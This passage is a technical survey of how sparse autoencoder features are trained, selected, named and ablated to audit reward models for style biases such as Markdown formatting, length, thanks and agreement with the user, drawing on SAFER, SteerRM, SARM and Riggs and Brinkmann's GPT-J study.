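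The second training stage, which uses preference data, has a clearer effect. Shi and colleagues reversed the labels of the pairs that ranked highest for safety, so better features should lower the safety score more. Reversing 0.5 percent of labels lowered the score from 92.3 to 83.1 with the full dictionary, but only to 91.1 with a dictionary trained without the second stage. At 5 percent, the scores were 71.8 and 73.8. This suggests the second stage mostly improved the very top of the ranking. That stage changed both the text and the choice of tokens, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

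None of these experiments measured style. Bold markers often occur mid-sentence, so a dictionary trained on every token trains on them directly, while one trained only on sentence-final tokens can represent only whatever trace of them remains at the full stop. The sentence-final dictionary may well be better for politeness or agreement with the user, which depend on whole sentences.

It also matters which tokens the features are read from. Shi and colleagues sum feature strengths over sentence-final tokens, which fits their second stage. Sun and colleagues average over all tokens except special ones, such as the marker for the start of the text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models whose preferences flip when a response is reworded, averages over all response tokens. Averaging this way with a dictionary trained only on full stops would apply it mostly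 to activations unlike any it was trained to reconstruct.

### Layer and size

The usual advice is to choose a layer fairly late in the network. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the source of the Top-K design that SAFER and SARM use, took activations five-sixths of the way up GPT-4 and three-quarters of the way up GPT-2 small. Layers at this depth should contain many features without being as specialised for next-token prediction as the final layers. A reward model's final layers lead to a score instead of a next-token prediction, so that reason for avoiding them doesn't directly apply.

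SARM's accuracy depends heavily on the layer it uses. With a 28-layer Llama model, it scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2 at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21. SARM discards everything above the chosen layer, so the layer-7 version is also a much smaller model, and its low score may be due more to the missing layers than to a poor dictionary.

SAFER gives a fairer comparison because it keeps the whole reward model. Reversing 5 percent of labels using features from layer 4 of the 16-layer model lowered the safety score to 80.1, compared with 73.5, 71.8 and 63.4 for layers 8, 12 and 16. With 0.5 percent reversed, features from layer 12 lowered the score most. The best layer for finding safety features therefore varies with the test, but layer 4 was the least effective in both.

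Dictionary size made less difference. In the 5 percent test, dictionaries with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 entries gave safety scores of 65.0, 71.8 and 68.4, with no trend. Changing the number of active features had modest effects in both SAFER and SARM.

Size can still matter for a probe, because a larger dictionary can split one concept into several narrower features. Riggs and Brinkmann found separate features, with similar directions, for different parts of a web address, such as the slash after ".com". A "web address" probe that used only one of these features would miss the parts that the others detect. A dictionary with 131,072 entries per layer could split bold text in the same way.

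### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a well-chosen dictionary doesn't rebuild activations exactly. If e is the part of an activation that the reconstruction misses, then x = x̂ + e, and at the final layer the score splits into

r = w·x̂ + w·e + b

The features account only for the first term, so some of the variation in reward stays unexplained even with every feature included. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, lists this among the limits of its SAE tools.

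A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small error in the score. In the earlier toy example, the activation was (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the reconstruction was (2.0, 0.66, 0.88), so e is (0, −0.16, 0.12). With head weights of (0, 0.5, 0.5) and b at zero, the true score is 0.75 and the reconstruction gives 0.77. With weights of (0, 0.5, −0.5), the true score is −0.25 and the reconstruction gives −0.11. The reconstruction loss is 0.04 both times, but the score error is seven times larger with the second set of weights. When the reconstruction is at an earlier layer, the rest of the network can also amplify or shrink the error.

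It therefore helps to measure directly how reconstruction changes the score. Sun and colleagues ran real user queries through the Skywork reward model, replaced the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and recorded the absolute change in score. At layers 0 to 9, the squared reconstruction error was low, between 0.00006 and 0.004, with 34 to 50 features active, but the score still changed by 0.65 to 1.14. From layer 10 on, reconstruction error rose by orders of magnitude and the changes in score became erratic. Activations usually grow in later layers, which alone would raise the squared error but wouldn't explain the erratic changes in score.

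A shift of 0.65 to 1.14 isn't negligible. If two responses had equal scores and only one shifted by that much, the predicted chance of preferring the one that ends up higher would rise from 50 percent to between 66 and 76 percent. If both shifted equally in the same direction, it would stay at 50 percent. The absolute change in single scores can't distinguish these cases, so a more useful test for style bias would measure how much reconstruction changes the score gap within a matched pair. The shift also complicates ablation, because replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction changes the score both by removing a feature and by adding reconstruction error. Comparing the result with an unedited reconstruction separates the two effects.

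Sun and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries fail at later layers because reward training has moved those layers away from the base model. But when they tested the dictionaries on the base model, the reconstruction errors were about the same, which counts against this explanation. The problem may instead be the late-layer dictionaries themselves or how they were applied. Training a dictionary on the reward model doesn't always solve the problem either. Riggs and Brinkmann did this for layer 20, and the dictionary still had a very large squared error. They wonder whether late-layer activations in a reward model are sums of a few directions at all. SAFER's results at three-quarters depth, however, suggest that late layers can yield useful features.

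Some of the error is probably avoidable. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short final phase to SAE training that also penalises changes in the language model's next-token probabilities. This phase used 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run, and closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in prediction loss between original and reconstructed activations. For a reward model, which has no next-token probabilities, the loss could penalise changes in the score instead. Riggs and Brinkmann propose training on reconstruction and reward difference together, which would push the dictionary to keep the information that the score depends on.

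### Why an early-layer search finds surface style

Because of the layer test, Sun and colleagues searched for formatting features only in layers 0 to 9. Most of the 100 strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3, and the pattern was similar across their Llama reward models. They concluded that formatting bias is in the early layers.

Within the ten layers Sun and colleagues searched, the candidates do concentrate in layers 1 to 3, where an even spread would have put only 30 of the 100. This makes sense, since a model can detect a double asterisk in its earliest layers. But the search left out 22 of the 32 layers, so it can't show that formatting features are rarer there. Repeating it on other reward models with the same dictionaries and cutoff doesn't resolve this. Sun and colleagues expect later layers to mix format with meaning, as a feature for "well-organised answer" would.

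The restriction matters more for styles that aren't visible in the characters. To detect excessive agreement, a model has to compare the response with the opinion in the prompt, and to detect vagueness it has to work out how specific each claim is. Little of this processing can happen by the early layers. SARM's results support this. Its safety score was 43.8 with layer 7 and 82.9 with layer 10, so even telling safe responses from unsafe ones took more than the first quarter of the network. A search confined to early layers will tend to find asterisks, headings and list markers whether or not those are the main styles the model rewards. The claim that style sits in early layers therefore comes partly from where the researchers looked. Testing it would take dictionaries that preserve the score about equally well at every layer, and a search that ranks features from all layers together.

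## Finding the features that respond to style

The dictionaries described above have between 16,384 and 131,072 features per layer, far too many to read one by one. To narrow them down, researchers compare how strongly each feature activates on two groups of responses and keep the features that differ most. They can compare the chosen and rejected responses in a preference dataset, which finds features associated with chosen responses for any reason. Or they can compare the two halves of matched pairs, which finds features that respond to one style.

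### Chosen against rejected responses

In SAFER, Shi and colleagues used the first comparison to look for safety features. They ran each prompt with its chosen response through the reward model and added up every feature's strength over the last token of each sentence. Summed over the whole dataset, this gives a total h⁺ for each feature, and the rejected responses give h⁻. The feature's score is

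s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. A positive score means the feature is stronger on chosen responses. C keeps rare features from dominating the ranking. Suppose C is 10, and a feature appears only once, on a chosen response, with a strength of 0.2. It would get the maximum score of 1 without C, but gets 0.02 with it. A common feature with totals of 60 and 20 drops only from 0.5 to 0.44. SAFER's top-ranked feature scored 0.59, so its total on chosen responses was at least 3.9 times its total on rejected ones.

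Shi and colleagues ranked the features by the absolute value of s and showed GPT-4o examples of text on which each top feature was active. GPT-4o rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 features rated 5. To check the ratings, human annotators and GPT-4o both rated 500 random features. Their ratings matched for more than 80 percent of the features and never differed by more than two points.

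The rating step is meant to remove "spurious patterns", features that separate chosen from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety. A style audit would need to keep these features. If a bold-text feature were much stronger on chosen responses, GPT-4o would presumably rate it 1 and SAFER would drop it. An audit could use the same ranking but ask the rater to score relevance to presentation instead of safety.

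Shi and colleagues used these 32 features to rank preference pairs in the deletion test described earlier. For each response, they subtracted the total strength of the features that lean towards rejected responses from that of the features that lean towards chosen ones, and divided by the number of tokens. A pair's score is the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. Deleting the lowest-scoring pairs worked better than deleting pairs at random, as the retrained models' safety accuracy (in percent) shows:

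| | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| 4% deleted at random | 92.97 | 94.32 |
| 4% deleted using SAFER's features | 94.20 | 96.46 |

The gains are small but consistent. Across the five deletion rates in the main results, from 2 to 10 percent, every SAFER run beat every random run on both models. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs directly, and the best result on the 1B model was 92.84. As a group, the features contain useful information about which safety labels to trust.

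Individual features are harder to interpret, because the sign of s depends on which responses are marked as preferred in the dataset. GPT-4o described feature 11702 as emphasising the avoidance of harmful content, yet its score is negative, so SAFER counts it as unsafe. In one of its example pairs, a user asks how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The chosen response gives tips, and the rejected one refuses because the activity isn't "safe or positive". Pairs like this may explain the negative score, since the cautious language is in the rejected response.

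The same thing can happen with style. If the better answers in a dataset also tend to have lists, a list feature will score high even if the annotators never cared about lists. Training a dictionary directly on the differences between chosen and rejected responses doesn't separate the styles either. *BiasReducer* trained an ordinary SAE this way and found that the feature that best matched each attribute had an average correlation of only 0.26 with it.

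### Matched pairs and the strength–stability score

Matched pairs remove most of this ambiguity because the content stays the same. For SteerRM, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then strip out the markup without changing the wording. One pair gives tips for a surprise birthday party, first with a heading and bold phrases in a bulleted list, then as plain lines. After filtering, they had 500 pairs, split evenly among chat, reasoning, maths and code. They checked 50 by hand and found no changes in content.

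For each pair, they averaged a feature's strength over all non-special tokens and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. Strength is the mean of these differences across pairs, and stability is their variance. They rescaled both quantities to run from 0 to 1 across all ten layers they searched, and combined them as

score = rescaled mean / (rescaled variance + ε)

where ε is a small constant. They discarded features with a negative mean and kept the ten highest scores out of about 1.3 million features.

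A small example shows what the score rewards. Two features have these differences over four pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Feature B | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A and B have equal means, so A ranks first because its variance is lower. This ranking makes sense if B responds to something peculiar to the first pair, but B could also be a good feature for tables in a set where only two of the four answers contain one. The score therefore favours markup that appears in nearly every formatted answer, such as bold text and bullets, over rarer kinds. Finding features for tables would require a set in which every pair contains a table.

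When ε is small, the formula can also rank a feature with a small, consistent effect above one with a much larger average effect. Suppose the largest mean in the dictionary is 2, the largest variance is 3, both minimums are zero, and ε is 0.01. Then A scores about 43 and B about 1. A third feature whose difference is always exactly 0.04 scores 2, so it outranks B even though its average effect is 25 times smaller.

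The score also depends on a feature's scale. A feature that behaves exactly like B but is half as strong has half the mean and a quarter of the variance, so its score is about 1.9 instead of about 1. Halving A's strength would lower its score from 43 to 24, because A is so steady that ε makes up most of its denominator. Feature strengths often grow in later layers along with the activations. If they do so here, then among features that vary as much as B, the score is biased towards those in early layers, which might explain part of the concentration in layers 1 to 3. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance would largely avoid this problem. The notation in Sun and colleagues' formula could mean either, although their text describes stability as the variance.

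They also tested how many pairs the method needs. They repeated the selection with different numbers of pairs, switched off the ten selected features, and measured accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split, where the wrong answer has the more polished format.

| Pairs used | Features shared with the 500-pair selection | Change in Hard accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 of 10 | +0.8 |
| 100 | 6 of 10 | +1.4 |
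| 500 | 10 of 10 | +9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 10 | +6.8 |

Two random selections of ten features from 1.3 million would almost never overlap, so the overlap shows that even 50 pairs are enough to pick up a real signal. Sun and colleagues call the results from 100 pairs comparable to those from 500. This holds for average accuracy over the three splits, but the gain on Hard with 100 pairs was less than a sixth of the gain with 500. Even the selections from 500 and 1,000 pairs, which differed in one feature out of ten, gave results 2.4 points apart.

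The selection depends less on who wrote the pairs. With 500 pairs of Markdown and plain responses from RM-Bench, seven of the top ten features were the same, so the method is unlikely to have found just a quirk of the synthetic data. However, GPT-4o wrote most of RM-Bench's responses and may share formatting habits with GPT-4.1 mini.

The main limitation of matched pairs is that researchers have to choose the style first. To find politeness features, Sun and colleagues had to make a new set of pairs that differed only in politeness. Comparing chosen with rejected responses can reveal a style that nobody thought to look for, but researchers then need matched pairs to establish that the feature responds to that style.

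### How length enters through pooling

Both methods combine a feature's strengths at many tokens into one number, a step called pooling. If the responses differ in length, the choice of pooling can create or hide a difference between their numbers.

Suppose a hedging feature has a strength of 0.5 at the end of every sentence. Its strengths add up to 2 in a response with four sentences and 6 in one with twelve, but their average is 0.5 in both. If the chosen responses all had twelve sentences and the rejected ones four, the feature's SAFER score, leaving out C, would be (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. That is close to the 0.59 that SAFER's top feature scores, even though the chosen responses hedge no more per sentence. Every other feature that appears at a steady rate would also score 0.5.

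Real length gaps are usually smaller. In LMSYS Arena, winning answers average 192 words and losing ones 160, for which the same calculation gives 0.09. C reduces this value for rare features but barely changes it for common ones, so common features look preferred whenever chosen answers are longer. Shi and colleagues divide by length when they score pairs for deletion, but not when they select features.

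Averaging solves this problem but can hide verbosity. A response that makes the same point three times contains three times as much hedging as one that makes it once, and its average is the same. Averaging also dilutes a feature that appears in only one place:

| Feature | Sentences | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every sentence | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 in every sentence | 12 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
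| 2.0 in one sentence only | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2.0 in one sentence only | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | 2 |

The maximum is unaffected by length here only because the strengths don't vary. In real text they vary, so a longer response has more chances to produce a high value.

Researchers in other fields haven't found a single best rule for summarizing activations across tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which classifies text on environmental, social and governance topics, reports that the maximum worked best on two of three tasks and the last token's activation on the third. In *Latent Terms* (2026), a study of document search, sums did slightly better than maximums, probably because repeated weak activations add up to useful evidence. For style, this suggests using a sum or average for bold text, which recurs throughout a response, and a maximum for an apology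 that appears once.

Another option is to avoid pooling. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) read features only at the last token and compared how often each was active on chosen and rejected responses. A longer response can't raise this count just by having more tokens, but the last token's activation may still contain information about length. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared a reasoning model's responses of under 1,000 tokens with those of over 8,000. The SAE directions most active on the two groups formed separate clusters, weakly in early layers and more clearly in middle and late ones.

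Length can also affect features that respond to words common in long answers. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, averaged a language model's features over the chosen and rejected responses in Anthropic's harmlessness data. As expected, some of the features with higher averages on rejected responses concerned crime and violence. Others had labels such as "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language". The researchers read the examples and found that the chosen response was often a single irrelevant sentence, while the rejected one answered the harmful request at length. The long answers had more transitions and quotations, so averaging didn't remove the effect of length.

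One possible correction is to subtract a baseline. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) grouped preference pairs by topic, measured how strongly a group of features was associated with chosen responses within each topic, and subtracted the association found in the other topics. If longer chosen answers raise a feature's score in every topic, the subtraction removes that effect. They also kept only results that had the same direction in two separate halves of the data. This check is weak on its own, because a feature with no real association would pass it half the time.

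However, the subtraction can remove the style bias that an audit is meant to find. If annotators prefer bold text equally on every topic, a bold-text feature is associated with chosen responses equally on every topic, and the subtraction gives zero. The method is therefore good at finding topic-specific preferences but can miss style bias, which is often general. Comparing only chosen and rejected responses of similar length would control for length without cancelling a general preference.

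### When the contrast finds finished answers

Good and bad responses can differ in more than length. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried to find features for good reasoning and concluded that they had mostly found features for finished answers. They took 1,000 responses with rewards of at least 2.0 and 1,000 with rewards of 0.5 or less from reinforcement-learning runs, where each response had a reward between −1 and 3. They then trained an SAE on activations from layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed these responses. Llama 3.1 8B is an ordinary language model, and the researchers used the rewards only to sort the responses, so the study is relevant to how researchers select features but not to what a reward model represents.

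They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and mapped them into two dimensions. Some increase was guaranteed, because they had chosen those features for separating these same texts.

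A public dictionary for the same model, trained on ordinary text, didn't separate the groups even when the researchers selected the 50 features that differed most between the groups (silhouette score 0.02). They therefore attribute the 0.79 score to fitting both the SAE and the feature selection to this dataset. Testing the selected features on responses not used to select them would guard against this.

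The good and bad responses also differed in obvious ways. The median length was 1,211 words for good responses and 453 for bad ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 percent of good responses and 69 percent of bad ones. All the good responses closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 83 percent of the bad ones. To see how well such cues could distinguish good responses from bad ones, the researchers trained simple classifiers without any SAE. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random good response above a random bad one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

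| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer-formatting words | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation is "solution completeness", but the table supports a somewhat weaker claim. The 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20 either way, and removing the answer-formatting words hardly affected the word-based classifier, so the groups must also differ in other vocabulary. The classifiers also don't show which of these cues the selected SAE features respond to. The study does show that a good–bad contrast can look like a difference in reasoning when a few surface cues can separate much of the data. Auditors checking for style bias should run the same simple classifiers on their chosen and rejected responses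 before interpreting any features.

### Automatic names and their errors

Once the features are shortlisted, a language model usually names them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical procedure. The researchers sample texts on which a feature activates at various strengths and ask a language model for a description of 10 to 20 tokens. A model then predicts the activation strengths from the description alone, and the correlation between predicted and actual strengths measures the description's quality.

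The weak point is the sample of texts. If they share both a topic and a format, the language model has to guess which one matters, and it often picks the topic. Sun and colleagues give several examples among the features that their matched pairs selected:

| Feature | Automatic name | What its strongest examples share |
|---|---|---|
| 49738, layer 1 | Software installation and usage instructions | Markdown headers and code blocks |
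| 41935, layer 3 | Data structures and functions in programming | Asterisks and underscores used for emphasis |
| 20985, layer 3 | Programming or code syntax elements | Asterisks and hyphens in code comments |
| 46824, layer 0 | Formatting elements or emphasis | Double asterisks |

Feature 49738 is the most clearly misnamed. The mistake is understandable, because software documentation is full of headers and one of the feature's top examples is a header that reads "Installation". Searching the names for formatting would miss this feature, as it would the bold-text feature described earlier. Feature 20985 may have the right name but may be a questionable selection. The asterisks in its examples belong to program comments, so switching the feature off could affect how the reward model judges code.

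Bad feature names are a bigger problem when researchers compare chosen with rejected responses, because they then select features based on how a language model interprets the examples. A model asked about presentation might well reject feature 49738 as a software feature. With matched pairs, researchers have already seen the feature respond to a change in formatting before anyone names it.

Such errors also occur outside formatting. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined cases where a model trained to explain features seemed to get them wrong. Poor automatic names accounted for 43.5 percent of these cases, and only 27 percent were real mistakes by the model. There is also no set of correct names to check against, and *DECODE* (2026) notes that different quality measures can disagree about the same description. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*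 (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat automatic names as hypotheses.

A feature's name is a hypothesis that can easily be tested by writing new text that fits the name and checking whether the feature responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled in the public database Neuronpedia as web development instructions. Texts written to match that label didn't activate the feature, because it responds to code in the Dart programming language. Another feature had a name about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

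Testing feature 49738 requires two texts: installation instructions in plain prose and a recipe with Markdown headers. If only the recipe activates the feature, it responds to headers and is mislabeled. If neither does, it may respond only to headers in text about software, and would then not activate on headers in most other answers. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues suspect a similar split for bold text, with separate features for bold in Markdown and in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They therefore group features that tend to be active together, which makes them less likely to miss a bias in one context because the feature they chose covers only another.

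## Measuring how much a feature moves the reward

A feature that responds to style may have little or no effect on the score. In the earlier example, features A and B both rose by 1.0 on average when an answer gained Markdown, but A got the higher selection score because its increases were steadier. If the reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, with weights of 0.02 for A and 0.5 for B, formatting raises the score by an average of 0.02 through A and 0.5 through B. On the first pair, where B rose by 3.0, A adds 0.018 and B adds 1.5, which is enough on its own to raise the preference for the formatted answer from 50 to 82 percent. An audit that kept only A would miss most of the bias.

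### Why the score can ignore a style feature

A reward model starts out as a language model, which needs many features unrelated to quality. For example, it has to track an open bold phrase to predict the closing asterisks. Reward training can leave such a feature in place without giving it any influence on the score.

Correlation with the score can't reliably identify which features affect it. Suppose that in some dataset a bold-text feature and a length feature always have equal strength, and the score depends only on the length feature. A regression of the score on the bold-text feature would attribute the full effect to it, but removing that feature would not change the score. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses an example of this form and proves more generally that natural texts can only show how a model's output changes along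 combinations of activations that occur in those texts. An ablation can move the activations in a direction that never occurs, where two models that agree on every observed text can respond differently. Matched pairs can separate bold text from length, but they can't separate two features that both respond to the asterisks that mark bold text.

Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models, using the probability of the correct answer as the output. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards because it showed a clear contrast, so the overall results are better evidence. Among ablations that had any effect, an estimate based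 on gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for a linear probe.

The probe did worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. In three of the models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable estimated effect but a probe prediction of about zero. The probe read only the final token, and almost all of these features were inactive there. A final-token probe could also miss a bold-text feature that is active only in the middle of an answer.

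### Removing a feature and running the model again

The direct test is ablation. If a feature has strength z and direction d, researchers subtract its contribution from the activation x, run the remaining layers and compare the scores:

Δr = r(x − z·d) − r(x)

A negative Δr means the feature was raising the score. The feature is subtracted at every token where it is active. Its contribution to a style bias is how much the score gap between the two versions in a matched pair changes when it is removed from both. If removing a feature lowers the Markdown version's score by 0.5 and the plain version's by 0.1, the feature accounts for 0.4 points of the gap.

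Subtracting from the original activation also avoids the reconstruction error described earlier, which comes from replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treat the part of the activation that the dictionary misses as a separate component and leave it in place when they remove a feature.

Setting a feature to zero is reasonable because most features are inactive on most inputs. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) contrasts this with neurons, for which zero has no special meaning. The argument is weaker for a feature that is active in nearly every chatbot answer, as a bullet-point feature might be. Replacing that feature's strength with its average strength would measure the effect of having more or fewer bullet points than usual.

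Ablation can also miss the effect of a feature that has a backup. Suppose later layers add 1.0 to the score if either of two bold-text features is active. When both are active, the score drops only if both are removed. Dictionaries often split one concept across several features, so this could be common.

### Estimating thousands of removals at once

Ablation needs a separate run for each feature on each response. For a dictionary of 32,000 features and 2,000 preference pairs, that is up to 128 million runs for a single layer. Researchers therefore estimate the effects first, using the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, ∇r, which gives the change in score for a small change in each entry:

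Δr ≈ −z(∇r·d)

They add this up over the tokens where the feature is active. One forward and one backward pass provide the gradient at every token, and the rest is multiplication, so they can estimate the effect of every feature in the dictionary from a single response. This method is called attribution patching. In the version of the earlier toy example where the bold feature contributes 0.8 to the score, the estimate is −0.8, which is exact because only a linear head follows.

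At earlier layers, the score can depend nonlinearly on a feature's strength. Suppose a feature for thanking the user has diminishing returns, adding 4z − z² to the score at strength z, for z up to 2. At a strength of 1.5 it adds 3.75, so removing it lowers the score by 3.75. But the slope at 1.5 is only 1.0, so the linear estimate of the change is −1.5. Integrated gradients improve on the linear estimate by averaging the slope at several points between the feature's actual strength and zero. At 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, the slopes are 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Their average is 2.5, and multiplying by −1.5 gives the correct change of −3.75. Each point requires an extra forward and backward pass.

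Marks, Rager and colleagues found that the plain linear estimate was accurate for most SAE features in a small language model. It underestimated the true effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients with ten points helped considerably. Sun and colleagues found most of their formatting features in those same layers, so a quick linear screen could underestimate the effect of formatting in particular.

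Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the edited component. They propose computing a correction from the curvature of the output along the edit, then dividing it by the linear estimate. In the thank-you example, the correction is −2.25 and the estimate is −1.5, so the ratio is 1.5, which is clearly too high to trust the estimate. Adding the correction to the estimate gives −3.75 again. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version of the method that splits the edit into five steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task at that scale. They tested components such as attention heads, not SAE features.

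A screen can also miss important features. *AtP* (2024) describes cases where large positive and negative effects nearly cancel in the gradient, so an important component looks irrelevant. Ablating only the highest-ranked components would catch false positives but not these omissions. The paper recommends ablating the highest-ranked components first and then random groups of the rest, to estimate how much the screen missed.

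The accuracy of a linear estimate also depends on the size of the edit. When Guo and colleagues changed a feature by about its largest observed strength, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect for nearly every feature. At five times that size, the estimate was off by more than half for most features. Removing a feature never changes it by more than its own strength, so linear estimates work better for ablation than for pushing a feature far above its normal range.

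### Reading a feature's weight from the head

At the final layer, a feature's effect takes even less compute to calculate. If the head has weights w, a feature with direction d and strength z adds z(w·d) to the score. *reward-lens* calls w·d the feature's reward alignment and computes it from the dictionary and the head, without running the model. Many models rescale the activation just before the head, so even here the calculation can be slightly off.

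Applying the same calculation at earlier layers is riskier because it leaves out what the later layers do with the feature. *reward-lens* illustrates this with whole sublayers instead of SAE features. It measured how much each of the 64 sublayers in two reward models contributed directly to the score, then replaced each sublayer's activations with those from the rejected response and recorded the change in score. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.45 to 0.13. On one Skywork pair, the last three feed-forward blocks had the largest direct contributions, but replacing activations in the first two layers changed the score most, in one case by 30 points.

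Early layers have an effect because everything later depends on them. The weak effect of the last layers is harder to explain. The paper suggests that parallel paths compensate, but almost nothing comes after the final block to do so. A swap can also have little effect because the other response's activation contributes about as much, in which case deleting the block would still matter. The experiment used one preference pair per quality tested, and the library's author hasn't yet run the SAE version. The result is a good reason not to read weights directly at early layers, but it doesn't count against attribution patching, whose gradients pass through all the later layers.

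### Riggs and Brinkmann's preference model

In 2024, Riggs and Brinkmann estimated feature effects and then ablated features in this way on their GPT-J reward model, using the six dictionaries described earlier. From Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. They used attribution patching with four integration steps to estimate the effects of about 32,000 features, then ablated each of the 300 with the largest estimated effects. This took about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate them all.

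They then wrote short answers designed to activate the features they had found, and compared the scores with and without the features:

| What the features respond to | Features removed | Effect of removal | Did it close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 1 | Raised the score, by 1.2 in one example | No |
| Parts of web addresses | Up to 5 | Raised the score | No |
| Repeated text | 2 | Raised the score, most for exact repeats | Mostly, in one example |
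| "Thank you" and "No problem!" | 4 | Lowered the score | Only for some wordings |
| "I stand corrected" and "You're right" | 3 | Lowered the score | No |

The gap is the difference in reward score between an answer with the phrase and a comparison answer without it. If the features captured the phrase's whole effect, removing them would make the two scores equal.

The feature for "I don't know" was in layer 12 and was strongest on the word "know". In one preference pair, removing it raised the chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The feature wasn't active on the rejected response, so its score stayed the same. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rise of 1.23 multiplies the odds of preferring the chosen response by 3.4. The rise is nearly as large as the model's average gap between chosen and rejected responses, which was 1.36 on its training data. On a prompt where "I don't know" was the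 intended reply, that reply scored −7.19, lower than a joke and an irrelevant sentence about Paris. Removing the feature raised the score of every example where it was active, but part of the difference in scores remained. Punctuation explained some of the rest, since versions that ended with it scored higher.

Riggs and Brinkmann came closest to a systematic test with the repetition features. One feature responded to repeated text and the other to the punctuation after it. They removed both and averaged the results over five questions with four wordings each. The effect was largest when an answer repeated an earlier one exactly, small when it paraphrased the earlier one, and absent when the answers were unrelated. Removing the next few features as well didn't completely close the gap in reward.

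The results on thanks and agreement are the most relevant to style. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Removing the four related features lowered the score substantially, and for two versions of one wording it fell to the plain answer's score. Riggs thought the assistant never said this phrase in the training data, so the increase may reflect a failure on unfamiliar text more than a learned preference for thanks. Conceding that the user was right also raised the score on questions about Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Removing three features lowered the score, but not to its original level.

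The remaining gaps may be partly due to features that nobody removed, or to the part of the activation that the dictionary didn't reconstruct. The added phrases also changed the text in other ways, such as its length and punctuation, so the features for one phrase may not account for the whole change in score. The search was limited to pairs with very large score gaps, and the test answers were under 100 tokens long. Features for film titles and famous names looked important in the ablations, but the researchers couldn't use them to change scores by editing text.

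A reader of the study later counted phrases in the preference data. "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen response in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. If nothing else differed within these pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry penalties would be about 1.55 for a web address and 0.33 for "I don't know". The imbalance for web addresses is easily large enough to explain why the model learned to penalise them. The measured effect of 1.2 for "I don't know" is much larger than 0.33, but it comes from one of the examples where removing the feature changed the reward most, so the average penalty may be smaller.

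### Could people find these biases by reading answers?

Another reader asked whether the SAE was necessary. The reader suggested that people could read the highest-scoring answers, notice that many are long or contain "thank you", and then lengthen other answers or add "thank you" to them to see whether their scores rise. The reader said AI companies already do this and had found strong biases this way, including the one towards length.

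Riggs replied that features suggest hypotheses and also help isolate their effects. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also delete the punctuation at the end, which affects the score separately. Comparing the active features before and after the edit could reveal this side effect. This works only if the dictionary contains features for the side effects, and the gaps in the table above suggest that it often missed something.

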